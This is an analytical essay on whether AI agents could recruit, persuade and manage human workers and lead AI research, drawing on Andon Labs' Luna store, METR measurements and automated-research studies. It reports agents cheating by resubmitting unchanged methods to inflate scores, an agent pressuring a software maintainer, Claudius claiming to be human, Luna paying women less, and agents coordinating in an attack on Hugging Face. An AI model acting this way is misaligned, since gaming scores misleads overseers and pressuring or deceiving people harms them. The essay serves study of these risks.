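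Applicants didn't seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. They accepted offers at a similar rate after AI and human interviews, and nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But they found the AI's voice less natural, technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones.

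In all of these cases, human recruiters decided whom to hire after reading the results and looking at a standardised test. The AI got more useful information out of the conversation, which is an important part of recruitment, and the experiment was large enough to make this result hard to dismiss. It is less clear that the result applies to hiring researchers. A firm knows what a good customer service worker sounds like, and can conduct thousands of similar interviews. An AI looking for someone to improve a training method would have to decide which skills mattered and recognise a good answer, possibly in an area beyond its own knowledge.

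### Making an offer that people accept

RentAHuman's workers often can't tell who is employing them, or whether they will be paid. One of the researchers on the February study applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot. The employer never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 jobs that employers had marked as completed, 35 had no accepted worker. These employers may not all have taken free work, but the site's payment system gives little protection to someone who does a task as part of applying for it.

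Employers, on the other hand, worry that they can't see the work being done. YeckehZaare found that employers asked for photographs as proof in 37.1% of the listings in May, for video in 26.6% and for something that identified the worker in 30.9%. People who badly need $25 may put up with this. An experienced engineer has other offers, and would probably want a contract, a deposit and some idea of who the employer was.

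A sufficiently persuasive system might overcome such doubts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are more convincing evidence than a survey of opinions, since people gave up real money they could have kept.

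But giving money is a single decision, and regretting it the next day doesn't undo it. An engineer on a six-month project can leave at any time, and during those months they will talk to friends, hear from other employers and notice whether earlier promises were kept. An argument that persuades the engineer in one conversation may not persuade them to stay after a third late payment, and a false one could do lasting damage once they find out. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how a system might get people to say yes, but very little about whether it could hold a skilled team together for months.

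The result is still worth taking seriously because a recruiter doesn't need to persuade any particular person. A system that can write to 10,000 engineers at almost no cost needs only a handful to be interested, and those who accept will tend to have fewer objections to the arrangement. Ordinary companies also keep staff mainly through pay, interesting work and competent management, so a system with enough money to offer a good salary might not need to be more persuasive than a typical employer.

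This advantage disappears when the system needs one specific person to cooperate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal is weak evidence about what a more capable system could do, but influence over developers depends on getting specific people to cooperate, because few people are in a position to change a leading company's next model.

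### Who is responsible when an agent hires someone

No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be a party to a contract or appear in court if it fails to pay. According to the commentary in JURIST, the real employer could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the marketplace. If a user has given an agent a payment card and a login, the user seems the obvious one to pursue, but this is less obvious if nobody can identify the user or if the agent has gone far beyond its instructions.

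Whoever is responsible for the agent may also acquire the duties of an employer. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their work. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, so the law is not settled. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the more the arrangement looks like employment. An agent that gave an engineer detailed instructions every day could therefore leave its owner with obligations the owner had not considered.

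Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because it usually depends on what someone intended or knew. An agent can divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent. A worker who does one of them may not know what it is for, and the person who deployed the agent may never have seen the instruction. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, and proposes holding users and workers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. This would give users a reason to supervise an agent before letting it hire people. It seems harsher on workers, who often cannot find out who wants the job done or why.

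Existing law may already allow a company run by computers. JURIST describes a thought experiment from a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this, and that outsiders would hardly notice. But people start his company, and it already has bank accounts, contracts and a legal identity when the computers take over. This is much closer to people delegating management to computers than to an agent starting with nothing and having to persuade a bank, a marketplace and an engineer to deal with it.

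## Dividing the work and managing the people who do it

Once people have agreed to work for an AI system, someone has to tell them what to do and notice when the work goes wrong. Under delegated management, a company can hand these duties to an AI one at a time and leave the rest with its human managers. A system that hires people independently has to perform all of them from the start.

### What a manager does

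Suppose an AI system is trying to make an open-weight model better at finding security flaws in software. It has hired one engineer to run the training and five security experts to write examples.

The system must split the goal into tasks. The experts need to write flawed programs with corrected versions, someone must set aside examples for testing, and the engineer can't start the main training run until there are enough examples for both training and testing. Splitting the goal well takes an understanding of the whole project, because a mistake in the split affects everyone's work. If the same examples are in both the training and test sets, all six people could do excellent work and still not find out whether the model had improved.

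An AI system needs information about people's strengths and weaknesses to assign them tasks. One expert may understand web browsers better than the others, and another may be slow but almost never wrong. The system can read CVs quickly, but it has to learn most of this by observing people's work and update its assessments as they improve or lose interest.

The system also has to give people enough context to make sensible decisions on their own. Language models write instructions easily, but judging what an expert doesn't know is harder, because the system may have read thousands of pages about the project that the expert has never seen. The brief needs enough detail that the expert doesn't have to guess, but few people will read 40 pages.

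Someone then has to check the work. Software can often confirm that a program contains the flaw an expert describes. Checking whether the examples are varied enough to teach the model anything is harder, and judging a research result is harder still.

Sooner or later the workers will disagree. For example, the engineer might say that the experts' examples are poor, while the experts say that the engineer has changed the required format twice. The system has to find out what happened and decide, which may mean refusing somebody's request. Developers train language models to be helpful, and a model that has learned to please whoever is writing to it may agree with each side in turn.

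All of this depends on remembering what people agreed, including deadlines, rates of pay and who may spend money. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. An agent that works for months produces far more text than fits, so it saves notes and searches them later. This fails when the agent has no cue that a relevant note exists and so doesn't search for it.

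### Why large teams need hierarchies

On a small team, everyone can talk to everyone else. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Most pairs have no reason to talk, but suppose one in ten needs a half-hour conversation every week. On a team of 10, each person would spend about 27 minutes a week on these conversations. On a team of 100 it would be about five hours, and on a team of 1,000 about 50 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

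Organisations avoid this by having people talk mainly to a manager. If each manager has eight reports, 4,096 workers need 512 managers, who need 64 managers above them, then eight, then one at the top. That makes 585 managers on four levels, for a workforce slightly smaller than OpenAI's in July 2026. The organisation has to maintain 4,680 reporting lines, whereas the workers alone could form nearly 8.4 million pairs.

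This structure adds 585 salaries and makes information travel more slowly and less accurately. News of an engineer's discovery may have to pass up four levels and down four more to reach a colleague in a distant branch who could use it. If each of those eight steps lost a tenth of the remaining detail, only 43% would arrive. The one-tenth figure is invented, but the effect is familiar to people who have worked in large companies.

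Small projects need little hierarchy. Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes perhaps ten people at most, and one competent manager can keep track of them. Hierarchy becomes important when an AI system is using thousands of staff to try to surpass the best existing model.

### Copies of one AI in the managers' posts

An AI system could fill all 585 posts with copies of itself. Because the copies would have the same training, they would use words in the same way and wouldn't need to learn one another's habits. They could also write to and search a single record of the project, which would let the engineer's discovery reach the other branch in one step.

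The hierarchy might also need fewer levels. A human manager has time to look after only a limited number of people. If one copy could manage 64 people as well as a person manages eight, 4,096 workers would need 65 copies on two levels. The system could instead give every worker a personal manager, but then the 4,096 copies would have to coordinate with one another.

A shared record helps only if the right copy reads the right part of it. If each of the 4,096 workers wrote 500 words a day, the record would grow by two million words a day, roughly the length of 20 novels. Some copies would have to summarise it for the others, and they could leave out important details, as human middle managers can. Copies can also get in one another's way, as they did early in the Bun port. Because they have the same training, they probably share many blind spots, so 585 copies might all miss a problem that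 a mixed group of human managers would catch.

METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated with one another during an attack on the website Hugging Face the previous month, but this is not evidence that they can manage people.

Copies of an AI could plausibly remove much of the expense and delay of middle management. But an AI manager would not make people read or think faster, and people whose tasks overlap would still have to talk to each other, as when two engineers need to agree on changes to the same piece of code.

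### Workers who know more than their manager

A worker usually knows how hard they have tried, but the manager often doesn't. If an experiment fails, the engineer who ran it knows whether they were careless, but the manager may see only the failure. Economists study this as the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent (here the worker, not an AI system) who has different interests and better information.

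One remedy is to pay for results. Suppose that careful work raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%, and that the worker would accept the extra effort for $200. A bonus *B* for success makes the care worthwhile only if

(0.8 − 0.6) × *B* > $200

so the bonus must be more than $1,000. Luck plays a larger part in research. If careful work raises the chance of success only from 10% to 12%, the same effort requires a bonus of more than $10,000. Most people would rather have a salary than a small chance of a large bonus, so employers of researchers mostly pay salaries and rely on other ways of judging effort.

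The other remedy is to watch the work. An AI manager might be unusually good at this because it could read every message and every line of code, which no human manager has time to do. But people respond to what their manager measures, so an engineer who knows the system counts code changes can make more small ones. The AI could miss useful work, since an hour of thinking may leave nothing to read. Constant monitoring could also drive away the best engineers, who can easily work elsewhere.

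An AI manager is itself a worker for its owner. The owner sees the results and some of the messages, but may not know whether the system is managing well until something goes wrong. Andon Labs, a company that studies this problem, gives AI agents small businesses to run and records what they do.

### From a vending machine to a store with employees

The company's first real business was Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, sold snacks and other goods in Anthropic's office. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

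In a second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and had revised instructions, more tools and some AI colleagues. Anthropic reports that the shop did better and Claudius became much better at good-faith business. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Claudius remained naive about contracts, security threats and impostors, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. Because so much changed at once, the improvement can't all be credited to the newer models.

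Other vending agents had similar faults. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. None made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help. One customer got an agent to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritise those scores over profit.

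These agents dealt mostly with customers. At Andon Market, a store that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, an agent also has employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the store through email, a phone line, security cameras and the workplace messaging service Slack.

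Andon Labs is the legal employer. It guarantees the employees' pay and says it will overrule Luna if a decision is illegal or unethical. Andon Labs has therefore delegated management to Luna, but on a very small scale and with unusually close supervision.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written for Andon Market's blog 13 days after the opening, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day. That week it had approved changes to the staff schedule and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone. When a checkout tool broke, it referred the problem to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. The post is publicity written by the system under test, so it is poor evidence of how well Luna managed, but it gives some idea of which decisions Luna could make alone.

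Luna failed to schedule staff around the opening and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in (SFist, 2026). It also delegated poorly. The Next Web describes two doctors who visited in June and tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the store had no authority to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Luna was more active when it saw something specific. After a security camera showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the rules in the staff handbook, according to the magazine Success. It also set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it had hired. Luna had too few employees for this to establish a general bias, but an ordinary employer could face a discrimination claim for it.

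### The dismissal

Luna's most serious failure involved the same handbook. Under one rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and, one Sunday when working alone, opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to the news aggregator TechFeed.

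Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reproduces some of the messages. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and told them not to rush. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Eventually, people at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and suggested a verbal warning, because it found no earlier formal step on file. When they told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, it recommended dismissal. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves. Luna had advised that a person should tell the employee in conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

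Reports differ on what happened before that. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* say that Luna had been giving warnings and arranging training for months. Mint's version is more convincing because it quotes Luna's statement that there was no formal step on file.

In *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, published on 14 August, Andon Labs described the case as the first it knew of in which an AI boss had fired someone. Its staff had supplied the reminder and a missing fact, and had asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", a fairly leading question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, remarks that Luna seems to have been led to the decision. I think that is right, and the case is weak evidence that an AI can manage people independently.

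 A human manager, as Petersson told several reporters, would have acted much sooner.

Once Luna had the relevant facts, its judgement was reasonable and even cautious. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. But replaying one decision can't test whether a model would have noticed the problem during months when nobody asked about it.

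A newer model didn't fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged the delay as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

Luna could be firm about a single event. When the employee it later dismissed wrote that they were leaving the store during a shift, Luna ordered them to stop, checked the door camera, saw the store was empty and reported the incident to Andon Labs. Lateness was different because each case was easy to excuse, and only the pattern was serious. Research projects often fail similarly, through a series of small delays that each have a good explanation.

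The employee also seems to have learned how much Luna would tolerate. Barmann recounts that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the employee bought them anyway. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

Andon Labs names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. A few lines of ordinary software could prevent this particular lapse by counting late arrivals and alerting Luna to the third, but it is much harder to decide in advance everything a manager will need to count.

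The store's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Ynet reports that Petersson blamed lenient management and a lack of business sense. But if the rent came out of that balance, five months of it would cost $37,500, almost all of the fall. In that case, the losses would be weak evidence of how well Luna managed its staff. One employee told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

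A later trial shows how much a weak manager can depend on good staff. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) relays that the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

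The baristas could correct Mona because kitchen workers know what happens to eggs in an oven. Expert engineers might correct an AI manager in the same way, so it could get by with less knowledge than they have if it listened to them. But it would have to tell sound objections from excuses, and Luna has handled excuses poorly.

### Platforms that manage millions of people

Companies such as Uber and DoorDash already use software to assign work to millions of drivers and couriers. The software predicts journey times, matches orders to people and sets prices, but it couldn't write a staff handbook or hold a conversation. It works because the companies have designed the job to require very little general judgement.

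| Management function | Delivery platform | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the goal | Each order is already one task | Someone must work out the tasks, and early results may change them |
| Assigning tasks | Software offers the order to a courier nearby | Few people may have the right skills |
| Passing on context | Two addresses and a few instructions | Months of earlier results and discussion |
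| Checking work | Location data, photographs and customers' ratings | Further experiments, which may themselves be unclear |
| Handling conflict | Fixed rules, with support staff for difficult cases | Arguments about what the evidence means |
| Remembering agreements | A database entry for every order | Notes and people's memories, often incomplete |

Assigning work and keeping records are almost fully automatic. Checking the work is largely automatic too, because a parcel either arrives or doesn't. People still design the rules and handle many of the disputes that the rules don't settle.

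Couriers rarely need to talk to one another, so the number of connections a delivery platform must maintain grows in proportion to its workforce. A platform with 100 couriers has 100 connections, rather than the 4,950 it would have if every courier had to talk to every other, and it doesn't need layers of managers to pass information between them. Paying per delivery also eases the principal-agent problem, because a courier who makes no effort earns nothing.

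A delivery platform can quickly identify reliable couriers. If a good courier is late with 5% of deliveries and a poor one with 10%, then after 500 deliveries each, the good courier will have been late about 25 times and the poor one about 50, a difference too large to put down to luck. But a manager who looked only at results would need many years to tell apart two researchers, one of whom succeeds with 20% of projects and the other with 10%. If each finishes four projects in a year, the better one has a 41% chance of having no successes, and the weaker one a 66% chance.

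Even a narrow program can provoke a dispute about its authority. Wikipedia's ClueBot finds and reverses vandalism without waiting for a person. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of the debates over whether to approve the bot, which at the time caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Contributors objected to some of its decisions, and its developers responded by refining its rules, limiting its authority and creating a formal way to challenge it. The bot took no part in those negotiations, so people did the part of management that it couldn't.

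Some of the work of building AI does resemble delivery. Experts can write training data separately, and an AI system can send a sample of it to other experts to check. The kind of software that platforms use, combined with a language model to write the briefs and answer questions, could probably manage this at a large scale today.

An AI manager could also try to make engineering more like delivery by cutting it into small jobs that software can check, as Sumner did in the Bun port. That would be much harder for a team looking for a new training method, because the team has no finished program to divide.

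## Deciding what research to do and judging the results

A team looking for a new training method can't afford to test every idea, so it has to choose which ones to try and then work out which of the apparent successes are real. An AI system could manage its staff faultlessly and still spend its whole budget on ideas that don't work, or build the successor around a method that only appeared to work.

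AI companies provide the best evidence on whether AI can make these choices. They already have the staff, money and compute, so if people there still choose the research, a lack of resources isn't the reason.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some results take minutes to check. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR test in which a model must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without changing what the tool does. Human programmers need about eight hours for this task. Checking the answer is much easier, because software can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare their outputs and running times.

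A new training method is harder to check because its effect may change with scale. Suppose a model's error falls as training compute *C* rises, where *C* = 1 is a small test run:

Old method: error = 10 × *C*^(−0.10)

New method: error = 9 × *C*^(−0.09)

In the small test, the new method has 10% less error. The two methods have equal error when *C* is about 38,000, and beyond that the new one is worse. A half-hour test on one GPU uses half a GPU-hour, while a 60-day run on 16,000 GPUs uses about 23 million GPU-hours, or 46 million times as much. At that scale, the new method's error would be about 7% higher than the old one's. These formulas are invented, but they show how a small test can favour the wrong method even when it is run honestly and carefully. Researchers can test at several sizes and extrapolate, but each larger test costs more, and only the full run shows for certain which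 method is better at full scale.

Chance also makes some bad ideas look like improvements. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work. If its test detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, the team will find 40 real improvements and about 48 false ones. Testing those 88 again would leave 32 real improvements and about two false ones, provided the errors in the two tests are independent. Repeating a test is easy when it takes half an hour on one chip, but very expensive when it takes weeks on thousands of chips.

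Some research has no agreed test for judging its results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next, meaning to make it behave as its developers intend. They argue that this research includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. The developers would then be confident that the next generation was aligned when it was not.

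### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR measured by hiring programmers. Understanding AI gives a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited METR's figure of at least 16 hours for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

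METR could give only a lower bound because its tests contain few tasks long enough to measure more. It had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

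A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-day job reliably. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, which was only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

The failures matter more if nobody notices them. When software can detect a failure, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which may still be far cheaper than paying a programmer. An undetected failure means the next experiment builds on a wrong result. If errors go undetected and each step has an 80% chance of being right, a six-step project has only a 26% chance of being right throughout.

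METR's tasks mostly allow this kind of checking. Metavert explains that METR concentrates on software engineering because success is clear and agents can verify their own work. Somebody has also chosen each task and written down its goal. A research leader must decide which tasks are worth doing and when to abandon a line of work, often months before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of how much work people can hand to AI, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could decide what work to do.

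### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has divided this work into more than 60 tasks and rates how automated each one is from 0 to 5. Epoch AI calls its list a first version, based on published research and brainstorming.

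At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all with no person involved.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the collaborating level or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

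This is a very rapid change, but "leads" is slightly misleading, because at level 4 a person still supplies the prompt and has usually decided that the task is worth doing. Also, 26% of the work doesn't necessarily produce 26% of the progress, since one good decision about which method to use in a large training run may matter more than thousands of routine jobs.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If Claude tends to overrate AI's part in a task, the index will be too high, and outsiders can't inspect the records to check.

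People at Anthropic can't watch everything its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, or between five and six for every employee. Automated monitors check the agents' actions, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people each week. But the monitors check for dangerous behaviour, so they may not flag an agent that carefully pursues a worthless idea.

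Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* compares Claude with employees at different stages of their careers. A new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy use, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to the essay, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

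OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar claim with different measurements. It reports that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

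The agents also needed help with the work itself. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting failures as well, the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it leaves out the tasks whose results are hardest to judge. The intern's success rate on ambiguous research could be much lower.

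OpenAI states that people set the priorities. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of the text that its agents produced, but this is weaker evidence, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the code for the project may run to thousands of lines.

Checking can also slow work that AI does well. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

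### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Faster coding matters here only if it leads to better models sooner. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, suggests a faster pace than the Risk Report did. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute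 wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the pace with that of an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared it with what would have happened without AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace would have risen to about 1.18 without it, so AI made the pace about 1.6 times as fast. That figure would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its pace. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of the Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

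Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which is about to sell shares.

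The estimate also relies on unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that there was no lasting acceleration. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

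A more important problem for research judgement is that the index measures performance on tasks that are easy to verify. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement. A model could improve at them twice as quickly while its choice of experiments improved slowly or not at all.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave much higher figures, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

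Even an accurate figure for individuals would be hard to convert into a figure for the company. Anthropic once suggested that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the individual gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that staff working five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right, a true twelvefold gain should have much more than doubled the pace, so METR's estimate is a good reason to think the employees exaggerated.

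Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So most of the speed-up at Anthropic seems to come from people directing AI labour. For AI to direct people instead, it would have to take over the choices that Anthropic's researchers still make.

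### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

A more direct test is to give an agent a research question and let it make all the choices. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

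Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for GPUs. It could search the web, run experiments and start other agents to help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' work in unusual detail. The agents couldn't find the answers to these questions online.

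The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents seem to have failed mainly in how they responded when an idea ran into trouble. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

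Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000. Each could see its remaining budget at any time, but kept revising a weak paper instead of paying for better experiments. A company making the same mistake would leave thousands of chips idle while it polished the report on a failed project.

Advice didn't help much either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When the AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

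Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. But both papers in their experiment were bad, so it can't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected good papers too.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. To check whether the setup had caused the results, they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could test its best candidate properly, and made most of the same mistakes. They couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do AI research.

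The results are good evidence that mid-2026 agents were poor at leading research on open-ended questions. They are weaker evidence of how much this slows AI progress, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of that progress depends on such questions. Much of the progress may come from patiently raising scores on existing tests, which agents do far better.

### When people supply the test

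In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems of this kind. Each was a fault in a small open-weight model, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one GPU, and shared the scores.

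The researchers put a lot of their own judgement into the scoring. For each of three to five tests, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on three tests and did nothing on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 37.5% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden to see whether improvements carried over to it.

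It did for all ten faults. In a separate check, agents that worked towards only one test produced methods that didn't carry over. People therefore did a large part of the research by choosing the tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they had no chance to debug or improve them. It isn't surprising, then, that on three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

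The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of two points, the best score would typically be about five points too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

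Some agents tried to exploit the same luck. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its problem. An AI system running a whole research programme would need to guard against this by both its own agents and any workers it paid by results.

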